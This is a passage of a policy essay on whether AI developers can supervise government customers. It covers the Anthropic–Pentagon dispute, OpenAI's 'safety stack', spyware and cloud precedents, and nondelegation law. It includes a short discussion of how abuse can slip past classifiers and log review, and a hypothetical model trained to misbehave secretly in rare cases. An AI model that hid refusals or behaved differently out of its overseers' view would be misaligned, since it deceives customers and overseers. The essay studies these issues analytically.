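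The Pentagon's best reply is that tests cover only some situations. A company might train a model to behave well in ordinary cases but fail in a rare case the company disapproved of. The D.C. Circuit majority found that fear reasonable. Lin answered that the government had given no reason to think its tests would miss such a change. The judges reasonably disagreed about how much risk a defence secretary must tolerate.

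But the power that worried the majority would be a poor means of oversight. A hidden refusal would deceive the customer, and an announced one would let the customer buy from someone else. Either would apply to every user of the new version, including those who had done nothing wrong, and would take effect long after the abuse that prompted it. The developer also doesn't learn what an agency has been doing by training or updating the model, so Anthropic could influence how Claude answered a question about protesters without learning that an analyst had asked one.

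### Classifiers and log review

A developer that wants to react to particular uses needs a tool that runs alongside the model. One such tool is a classifier, a smaller program that scores each prompt or answer for signs of a forbidden use and can then block the exchange or flag it for a person to read. Log review is a slower method in which staff or another AI model searches the stored prompts for patterns that no single exchange would reveal.

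On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only risk scores, which Anthropic could not read. A developer could do more to oversee an agency that used the developer's own service and let it keep the logs, but even a complete set of prompts may not show why the agency is making a request.

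Suppose the police agency with the list of names wants to spare the governing party's supporters. An analyst uploads 40,000 mortgage applications and asks the model to flag everyone who claimed a much higher income than they reported on their tax return. This is an ordinary fraud check, so a model trained to respect political freedom has no reason to refuse. A classifier would probably give the prompt a low score, and an engineer reading the log would see sensible police work. The model's logs wouldn't record the abuse, which took place a week earlier when an official decided which districts' applications to include. Nor would they record it if somebody later opened the results in a spreadsheet and deleted the names of political allies.

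Reading many prompts together would help somewhat, because an engineer might notice that every batch came from a district that had voted for the opposition. But the same pattern would appear if banks in those districts had reported more fraud. To tell the two apart, the engineer would need to know why the police chose those districts, which records they decided not to search, and what their managers had told them to look for. That information is in emails, meetings and people's memories, which a developer ordinarily can't access.

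A developer can also mistake lawful use for abuse. Detectives investigating a bribe might ask the model for everything it can find on an opposition politician. The prompt would look like political persecution even if the detectives had good evidence and a judge's warrant. If the developer's classifier blocked the request, the company would have obstructed a lawful investigation because it knew too little about the case.

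### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed, and it claims to have kept more control. It set three red lines, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract because the Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its "safety stack" as it sees fit, and OpenAI employees with security clearances remain "in the loop".

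The safety stack is the software that screens how people use the model. Tillipman reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company can run and update classifiers and check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. She thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it could prevent a forbidden use rather than only give OpenAI grounds to object afterwards. OpenAI also criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Lin's findings suggest that this criticism is largely fair in the case of Claude Gov, whose usage policy had no technical enforcement, although Claude's training still offered some protection.

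The cloud requirement helps more with weapons than with surveillance. It keeps OpenAI's models off "edge" devices, such as the computer aboard a drone, which makes it harder to build them into a weapon that acts without a connection. But searching a large collection of records is usually done in a data centre anyway, so the requirement helps with surveillance only if it lets OpenAI see how its models are being used.

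How much the cleared staff matter depends on what "in the loop" means. It could describe an engineer who reads flagged prompts every day, or one who helps when the software breaks. Having cleared employees does not by itself let a company see operations. Anthropic also had cleared employees, who adapted a Claude model for classified work, according to the commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, yet Anthropic still couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to Tillipman, he said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

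Outsiders can check very little of this. When Tillipman wrote in March, OpenAI had disclosed only some of the contract's language and had not said what type of contract it was, so the public could not tell how much the cleared staff see, what the classifiers screen for, or whether the Pentagon may overrule them. Dario Amodei reportedly called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, but he ran a competitor that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, and neither he nor OpenAI could publicly prove their position.

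It is also unclear whether the "any lawful use" clause or OpenAI's discretion would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that the law allows, a question Tillipman raises. If OpenAI's discretion prevails, the Pentagon has given one company the sort of live veto it accused Anthropic of wanting, and a stronger one than Anthropic ever had. If the clause prevails, the red lines are much weaker than OpenAI suggests. Altman's own description makes it more likely that the clause would prevail. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the Pentagon tolerates the safety stack because OpenAI's models are good, it could stop doing so once a competitor's models are as good.

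### Who decides what the limits mean

Tillipman mainly objects to how the parties wrote the limits. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit two uses outright. The language OpenAI disclosed starts from "any lawful use" and then refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. She argues that this leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits, because it initially decides what those laws allow and writes some of the policies itself.

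OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by changing its own policy. If that works, it is a protection, but officials can still interpret the same text differently later. Tillipman adds that nobody could assess how this provision would operate without the full agreement.

After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The limit on intelligence agencies is the easiest to apply because it depends on who the user is, not on what the user intends.

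The word "intentionally" causes more trouble. Tillipman points out that, if the contract does not define domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could argue that the ban covers only deliberate monitoring of Americans and not information about them found during another task. If the police agency's contract used the same wording, the agency could say that it was searching for mortgage fraud in records it already held and had come across details about people's politics by accident. Both statements might be true of each search even if the list contained only the government's opponents.

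Tying the limits to the law has some merit, because elected legislators wrote the statutes and courts have interpreted them for decades, whereas the boundary of "mass surveillance" is unclear. But a contract that only repeats the law gives the developer little to enforce that didn't already bind the government, and the agency under suspicion interprets it first. On the available evidence, Anthropic had the clearer prohibitions but could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them, while OpenAI may see more but left more of the interpretation to the Pentagon.

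### What a developer can do about a breach

If a developer discovers that an agency has broken the contract, the developer must usually keep working and seek relief later. Tillipman explains that the standard federal purchasing rules require this of contractors in a dispute with the government. The relief is usually money, and it may arrive months or years later. That suits a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but it does little for people whose records an agency has searched, because they are not parties to the contract and the money would go to the company.

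Many AI deals may lack even these protections. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of deal that falls outside the standard rules. Much of the reporting suggests such agreements are common for military AI. The statute that normally governs contract disputes does not apply to them, so a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reached the agency through a contractor such as Palantir, the developer may have to rely on its commercial agreement with that contractor, which can contain different rights.

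The developer's last resort is to end the contract and withdraw the model. Tillipman notes that this cannot undo a use that has already happened, and that it may not be possible in national security work. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it before a replacement was ready. In a public post on 27 February, Trump similarly threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was not helpful during the six-month phase-out. On a classified network, the government would hardly need such powers in the short term, because it already has a working copy that Anthropic cannot switch off.

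### A company that could see everything

A developer could overcome many of these limits if agencies gave it full access to their work. To judge the list of names, its staff would need to see whom the police suspected, what evidence they had, and why they chose some districts over others. To judge military uses, they would need to see targets, intelligence sources and plans for future operations.

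That would give some of the state's most sensitive secrets to a private company with investors, foreign customers and its own disputes with the government. If the company knew which politicians the police were investigating, it could use the knowledge to bargain over a contract or a new regulation. Even if it never made a threat, officials might treat it more gently for fear of this. Foreign spies would have another place to steal the secrets from. And the company's employees, as well as the police, would be reading details that people gave to a tax office or a mortgage agency.

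Security clearances reduce the danger, because employees who leak secrets can go to prison. But the same secrecy rules make it uncertain whether an employee who saw something wrong could report it to Congress, and an employee with a clearance still works for the company. A security officer would favor the arrangement Lin described, in which Anthropic received neither prompts nor risk scores.

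## How well have technology companies supervised their government customers?

Long before Anthropic wrote its two restrictions into a contract, other companies sold powerful tools to police forces and spy agencies on condition that they not misuse them. Some of those customers appear to have misused them anyway, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how the suppliers responded. NSO Group, Cellebrite, Microsoft and Amazon each tried to limit what governments did with their products. The British Post Office scandal involved the opposite problem, in which a state-owned body relied on its supplier's word and people went to prison.

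### NSO Group's human rights policy

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that lets its operator read a phone's messages, follow its location and turn on its microphone, often without the owner tapping on anything. NSO licenses it to state agencies to fight terrorism and serious crime. The company promised in its *Human Rights Policy* (2019) to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent misuse. Axios reported in *Controversial spyware firm claims new human rights safeguards* (2019) that NSO had already ended three contracts over abuses.

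NSO's contracts had strict written terms. Customers agreed not to target people for their political opinions and to cooperate if NSO investigated them. Where local law fell short, they also had to follow a procedure that included written approval from an independent oversight authority, so NSO relied on public oversight in the countries where it was likely to be weakest.

NSO Group had 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021, and its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) said it had "no visibility" into how they used Pegasus. Pegasus keeps an audit log of each operator's activity and targets, which the customer cannot alter. But the company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) says NSO reads the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. NSO can withdraw access from a customer that refuses to cooperate, but it first needs a reason to investigate.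 It said that the "vast majority" of recent allegations had come from outside the company, including from journalists and human rights groups.

Between 2021 and 2023, NSO opened 19 investigations and suspended or terminated six customers, at a cost of $57 million in revenue. A loss that large suggests the enforcement was not just for show. But the committee that decided whether to open a full investigation consisted of the chief executive, the general counsel and the executive in charge of client business, whose division stood to lose the customer.

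WhatsApp's lawsuit accusing NSO of hacking more than 1,400 WhatsApp users cast doubt on NSO's claim that it only licenses the software. The Record reported that WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony from NSO executives to argue that "NSO's customers' role is minimal". This is an opponent's account, and NSO could have carried out the infections without knowing why customers chose those phones. But if WhatsApp is right, NSO was much more involved in each hack than its reports suggested.

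The case also revealed that NSO had cut off ten government customers for abuse, according to *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. An NSO employee acknowledged that one of the ten cases involved Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler (the Guardian, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*). An English judge had already found that the ruler had hacked her phone.

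In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp more than $167 million. That October a federal judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed (Smalley, *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case*, 2025). The appeal was still open in May 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

None of this stopped people from using Pegasus against government critics. In March 2025 Amnesty International wrote to NSO about the targeting of Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that it had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society (Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025)). Nine months after this warning, somebody infected a Serbian student activist's phone with Pegasus, as forensic researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab confirmed in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy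 Student Activist* (2026). In October 2026 Citizen Lab said that Pegasus had also infected the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector, a prominent supporter of the student protests (KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026)).

Serbia's intelligence agency called the September findings "trivial sensationalism", and NSO did not respond to Smalley's questions for *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (2026). The forensic evidence identifies the spyware but not who operated it. NSO's customer records could help show who did, but the company says confidentiality prevents it from confirming who its customers are, even to victims.

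### Cellebrite's suspension in Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells tools that unlock a phone the police already have and copy what is on it. Its licence requires lawful use. In December 2024, Amnesty International (2024) reported that Serbian authorities had broken into the journalist Slaviša Milanov's phone without asking for his passcode or giving a legal basis for the search. While the police had the phone, someone used Cellebrite's tool to unlock it and installed spyware that Amnesty named NoviSpy. Amnesty discovered this by examining the phone.

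Cellebrite (2024) thanked Amnesty for raising the matter and promised to investigate. Ten weeks later, it announced that it had stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products for the time being. This is a good example of a supplier taking outside evidence seriously while the Serbian state was doing little to restrain its own police.

The suspension may have had little effect. In April 2025, two months after the announcement, Serbia's interior ministry renewed its licences for Cellebrite tools until mid-2026. Journalists at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found the purchase in public procurement data, according to SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*. The ministry bought more than 30 licences through a reseller in Belgrade, under a four-year deal signed in 2022. A purchase record doesn't prove that the tools worked, and Cellebrite had never said exactly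 which customers the suspension covered, so outsiders could not tell whether the police had lost the tools.

The spying continued anyway. In 2026, researchers found a new version of NoviSpy on the phone of a student whom the police had brought in for questioning, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026). Installing NoviSpy requires physical access to the phone, but the finding does not show that the police still used Cellebrite to unlock it.

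Cellebrite cut off Serbia, citing abuse of its tools, but has responded differently to similar evidence from other countries. In early 2026 Citizen Lab reported traces of a Cellebrite-linked application on the phones of activists in Jordan and Kenya. The company would not commit to investigating, and its spokesman said that "high confidence is not direct evidence" (Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*). Cellebrite is entitled to want strong proof before it drops a customer, but better proof might be in its own sales records or the customer's files, and nobody outside the company can make it check.

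Citizen Lab found evidence that the Russian authorities had used a Cellebrite tool on the activist Andrey Pivovarov after the company said it had stopped selling in Russia, according to Krapiva and Oribhabor (2026), in *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist*. Cellebrite replied that the hardware dated from before the current sanctions and that the Russians had used it without its consent, as reported in B92's *Skandal* (2026). If so, ending sales did not stop Russia from using equipment it already had. Anthropic similarly could not switch off a model on the Pentagon's classified network.

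After Cellebrite's suspension in Serbia, Amnesty International, which had persuaded the company to act, called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and phone-searching technology to Serbia until the country had independent oversight of such technology. Amnesty evidently did not think a supplier's decision was enough.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case is the closest of these to a modern AI deployment, because its customer, a military intelligence unit, used commercial cloud and AI services. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

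Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company promises not to look at what customers store. Its president, Brad Smith, writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it kept this promise while reviewing a Guardian story about the Israeli defence ministry. Investigators instead read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry.

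Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that some of its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft owned the computers that stored the calls, but it needed journalists to tell it what its customer was doing. A few months earlier, Microsoft had announced that it had found no evidence in another review that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. That review covered a narrower question than whether the military was conducting mass surveillance, but it did not bring the archive to an end.

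Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication, probably before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply other products to the ministry. The decision ended Microsoft's part in some of the work, but there is no good evidence that it ended the surveillance.

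Even so, Microsoft gave up military business during a war without a court order. If it had ignored the story, Unit 8200 would have kept the same storage and AI services. Letting Microsoft read its customers' files could catch such a case earlier, but it would also expose the files of hospitals, newspapers and other governments.

### Amazon's moratorium on police face recognition

Amazon instead stopped letting police use Rekognition, its service for comparing a photograph of a face with a large collection of others. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, ran photographs of members of Congress against a set of arrest photographs, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the group had used the default setting, which accepted matches at 80% confidence, and that police should use 99%.

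Amazon could recommend a confidence threshold for Rekognition, its face recognition software, but did not make police use one. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police user of Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it did not set a threshold. The following month, an Amazon executive, Michael Punke, wrote that the company had received no reports of misuse by law enforcement. Both statements may have been true, because someone the police wrongly identify may never learn that Rekognition was involved. A year later, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, told the American broadcaster PBS that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used the software.

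On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. The company said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

A general ban avoids some of the difficulties in the other cases, because Amazon did not have to work out which sheriff was behaving badly or accuse anyone. But the ban covered only Amazon's product, so police could still buy face recognition from firms such as Clearview AI. It also set no standard for how police should use the technology. A British court could do more. Two months after Amazon's announcement, the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that a Welsh police force had used live face recognition unlawfully.

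Amazon also decides what its moratorium covers. In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory revealed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon told the news site FedScoop that the moratorium applied only to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. Amazon may well be right, because Rekognition does much more than compare faces. But the public had to rely on Amazon's account of how the FBI was using it.

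### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The British government owns the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters run many of its branches. From 1999, the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster cover it. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, as English law allowed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

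English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster who blamed a shortfall on a software error therefore had to challenge a system that only Fujitsu fully understood, and the Post Office relied on Fujitsu's engineers to rebut the challenge.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution about how Horizon worked. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again. The people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry that nobody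 had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

The truth came out because the subpostmasters persisted. Computer Weekly published their accounts in 2009, and 555 of them later sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. He was also concerned about evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases, so he referred it to the Director of Public Prosecutions. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

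Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Most of the blame for the prosecutions therefore lies with the Post Office, which chose to bring them and kept quiet about the doubts. But it was able to do this for so long partly because the supplier's staff vouched for the system in court.

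Fujitsu knew Horizon better than anyone, but it also had a valuable contract and a reputation to protect. Its engineers were useful witnesses to how the software worked, but the courts needed someone independent to check their answers against the records and judge whether the software was reliable enough to convict someone. A police agency defending a list of names produced by an AI model might make the same mistake of relying on the developer's judgment, by asking it to certify that the model doesn't make things up.

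### Comparing the cases

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | What the company promised | What it could see | Who exposed the problem | What the company did | Did the practice stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Use only against terrorism and serious crime; no political targeting | By its own account, no live view; logs with the customer's permission | Mostly journalists, researchers and victims | Cut off ten government customers | No; researchers found new infections in 2026 |
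| Cellebrite in Serbia | Lawful use under its licence | No sign that it knew before Amnesty's report | Amnesty International | Suspended the "relevant customers" | The spying continued; Cellebrite's later role is unclear |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Its own business records, but not customer files | The Guardian and its partners | Disabled some subscriptions | Probably not; the unit reportedly moved the data |
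| Amazon Rekognition | Advice on settings, then a ban on police face comparison | Not even the number of police users, according to Jassy | Civil rights groups and journalists | Stopped serving police for this purpose | Not across policing; other suppliers remained |
| Fujitsu and Horizon | A reliable accounting system | The software, its known bugs and branch data | Subpostmasters, journalists and courts | Its staff vouched for Horizon in court | Yes, after years of litigation |

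In the three surveillance cases, the supplier acted after outsiders had done much of the investigating. Those outsiders had evidence to work from. Amnesty had an infected phone, and the Guardian had sources inside the Israeli military. If a police agency used AI to compile a list of names, the people affected would have no comparable evidence.

The cases also suggest that suppliers can provide some oversight. Cellebrite, Microsoft and Amazon all acted before a public body made them. They needed no new law or court order, and could cut a customer off within weeks of deciding to. Fujitsu's conduct was much worse, but public institutions, including ministers and the criminal courts, also failed the subpostmasters for years.

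However, the companies could generally change only their own dealings with the customer. They could not compel an official to explain a search, discipline the person who ordered it or make another supplier refuse the same work. They also chose which complaints to pursue. Cellebrite took Amnesty's evidence about Serbia seriously but dismissed Citizen Lab's evidence about Kenya, and Kenyan activists had no way to appeal.

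We can't calculate a success rate from these examples, because we mostly hear about supervision when it fails. If NSO turns away a government that would have spied on journalists, Citizen Lab has no infected phone to find. NSO said that it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales on human rights grounds in the year to April 2021, and some of those refusals may have prevented serious abuse. But failures also go unrecorded when the surveillance stays secret. In 2021 NSO said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus, but few people can report misuse if they don't know the spyware is on their phone.

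A developer that wanted credit for supervising its government customers in private could publish how many it had refused, investigated and cut off, and let an independent party check the figures. NSO used to publish some of these figures but left them out of its January 2026 report, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), and no law required it to restore them.

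## Does a private company have the authority to oversee a government?

No law required NSO to publish its figures because no law had made it a supervisor of governments in the first place. It took on that role by selling them something, and an AI developer would come to it the same way. The argument that a developer cannot take the place of an oversight body goes roughly like this:

1. Judging how the state uses force and surveillance is a public function.
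2. Whoever performs that function needs a legal mandate, independence from the agency, the power to compel answers, and somebody to answer to in turn.
3. A developer does not reliably have any of these.

If all three premises are true, even a very well-behaved developer is no substitute for an oversight body. But the premises don't imply that a developer must sell the government whatever it wants. Much of the dispute over Anthropic comes from treating a refusal to sell as a claim of authority to supervise the government.

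### Refusing, warranting and overseeing

A developer can decline to supply its model for some uses, and it can warrant the model's fitness by stating what the model does and doesn't do safely. Overseeing an agency is different because the developer would have to examine what the agency did, judge it and bring about consequences.

Hardly anyone disputes a company's right to refuse government business. It needs no public mandate to do so, because it is deciding only what it will do itself. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) calls the dispute "a procurement disagreement", in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. He compares Anthropic's position to a pledge by several robot makers not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. Even Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may "criticize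 the government and decline its business". Chinese law, by contrast, requires firms to support the state's objectives, as Elly Rostoum notes in an article for the think tank CEPA.

Warranties are also normal. Castro notes that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely impose safety standards and operating limits on their customers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He is right, but we would want Lockheed to state the jet's maximum safe speed. Anthropic's claim that Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare resembles that kind of safety warning. However, a commander can ignore a warning and take the risk, whereas the contractual ban Anthropic wanted would have taken that decision away.

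The ban on mass surveillance was mostly a refusal. Neither ban amounted to oversight, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. Anthropic would have come closest to overseeing the Pentagon if officers had phoned to ask for exceptions.

### Who may judge the state

Amnesty International, Citizen Lab and newspapers regularly judge governments without anyone's permission. The first premise can therefore only be that officials alone may make judgments with legal force, which oblige an agency to answer questions or stop what it is doing.

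David Gantt, a Harvard law student, argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026) that Anthropic's contract terms already came too close to private oversight of the government. He calls this "reverse regulation", meaning that private firms dictate the terms on which public institutions may use an important technology. He agrees with both of Anthropic's limits, but objects that the company was deciding for almost 350 million Americans what their military may do, although the public did not elect the company's leaders and cannot remove them.

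The terms limited what the military could do with Claude, but the Pentagon remained free to do the same things with another model, so this objection overstates their effect. The objection gets stronger, though, as a model becomes harder to replace. If only one company's model could do a job well, that company would come close to deciding, through its contract terms, whether the military did the job at all.

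Rozenshtein asks people who like Anthropic's limits to imagine a different administration in 2029 and a company such as xAI that refuses to let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be able to stop doing business with that company, and most people who supported Anthropic would probably agree. Someone who would accept Anthropic's judgment but not xAI's is trusting one company's values, and that trust doesn't justify letting developers in general oversee the government.

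People can also reasonably disagree about Anthropic's own limits. Rozenshtein suggests that AI analysis of public information might be what intelligence agencies need to find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce both civilian and military casualties. He may be wrong about both, but someone has to settle such questions for the whole country, and he thinks Congress should.

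### Could Congress appoint the developer?

If a developer lacks a mandate to oversee the government, Congress could try to give it one by law. But the US Constitution limits how much public power the government can hand to private parties, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck down the law, calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests often conflict with those of others. Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court found this "unquestionably valid" because the companies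 worked under the agency, which made the decision.

The US Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a modern programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company administers the fund, and the challengers said the FCC had let that company decide how much each carrier must pay. *Article I Leading Case*, in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that a panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit saw no problem because the company was wholly subordinate to the FCC, but the full court reversed the panel. The Supreme Court then upheld the scheme six to three. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports the Court's holding that the FCC had kept all decision-making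 authority and relied on the company only for "non-binding advice". The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and the company may not make policy.

Anthropic's usage policy does not seem to raise this problem, because the company was setting terms for its own product and the government had given it no public power. A law that made a developer the judge of an agency's conduct would be more doubtful. *Carter Coal* isn't an exact match, because the coal producers regulated other private businesses, while a developer would be overseeing part of the government. But if the developer's verdict decided which people stayed on the police agency's list of names, a private company would be exercising public power over private citizens, which is much closer to what the Court condemned.

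The cases leave room for a developer to advise a public body that makes the decision. If the developer works under the agency it oversees, it isn't independent of that agency. If it works under another public body, such as the GAO, that body is the overseer and the developer is its expert adviser. The only remaining option is for the developer to make binding decisions that no public body controls, which the doctrine exists to prevent.

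### Trade secrets and the Welsh police

An agency may also have duties that it cannot pass to a supplier. British equality law requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, live face recognition software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this in court, arguing among other things that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities.

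In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected the lower court's view that the complaint had "an air of unreality". The lower court had reasoned that nobody had shown that the software, NeoFace Watch, was biased, and that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The appeal judges accepted that they had no evidence of bias but said that relying on this put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority finds out about a problem before it harms people, and an authority that lacks the information it needs must try to get it. The officer's check did not satisfy the duty either, because people also misidentify faces and because the police learned nothing about the software from the check.

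The police had two pieces of evidence. A constable, Dominic Edgell, reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no bias. About 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men, though many of the false alerts for women matched two faces with very generic features. The larger problem was that he knew nothing about the people who walked past without setting off an alert. The police had deleted those people's data almost immediately to protect their privacy, so nobody could calculate how often the software went wrong for each group.

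The other evidence came from Paul Roberts, who worked for companies in the group that makes NeoFace Watch. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could tell from this whether the software was biased. The judges declined to decide who was right. They found it enough that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The maker's secrecy "may be understandable", they wrote, but it did not enable the police to discharge their own "non-delegable" duty.

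Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat the case as deciding whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. The court gave that work to the police, which makes sense because someone in a crowd cannot test the software that scans their face. But the duty concerns process, so a force that investigated carefully could still decide to use imperfect software. The remedy in this case was only a declaration that the police had broken the law.

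Bridges has no direct force in the United States or over military AI, but its reasoning applies to the police agency with the list of names. The court needed more than Roberts's word, even though he may have been honest. Similarly, if the agency bought its model from a developer that vouched for the model's fairness, the agency would still have to check for itself or find someone independent to do so.

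### Compelling an agency to answer

A contract can give a developer some right to information. NSO's customers had to cooperate with its investigations, and an AI developer could ask for logs or interviews on similar terms. But if an official refused to talk, the developer could do little except complain of a breach of contract or stop supplying the model. It could not put the official under oath or demand the emails in which managers chose whom to search for. The developer would have no rights over an agency that used a competitor's model. Gantt adds that federal courts would be very reluctant to order a sitting president to stop using AI in a military operation because of a contract with a software company.

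Agencies withhold answers from committees and auditors as well as from developers. But committees and auditors have a legal right to those answers, so an agency that refuses a valid demand from them is breaking a public duty, while one that refuses a developer may only be breaking a commercial promise.

### What the company wants and what it fears

An overseer that wants something from an agency may go easy on it, and a developer may want revenue. Direct sales to the Pentagon probably weren't Anthropic's main concern, since the agreement at stake was worth up to $200 million and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. Anthropic also gave up the agreement, though it could have kept the business by accepting "all lawful uses". A smaller developer, or one that sold mainly to governments, would have found it much harder to refuse.

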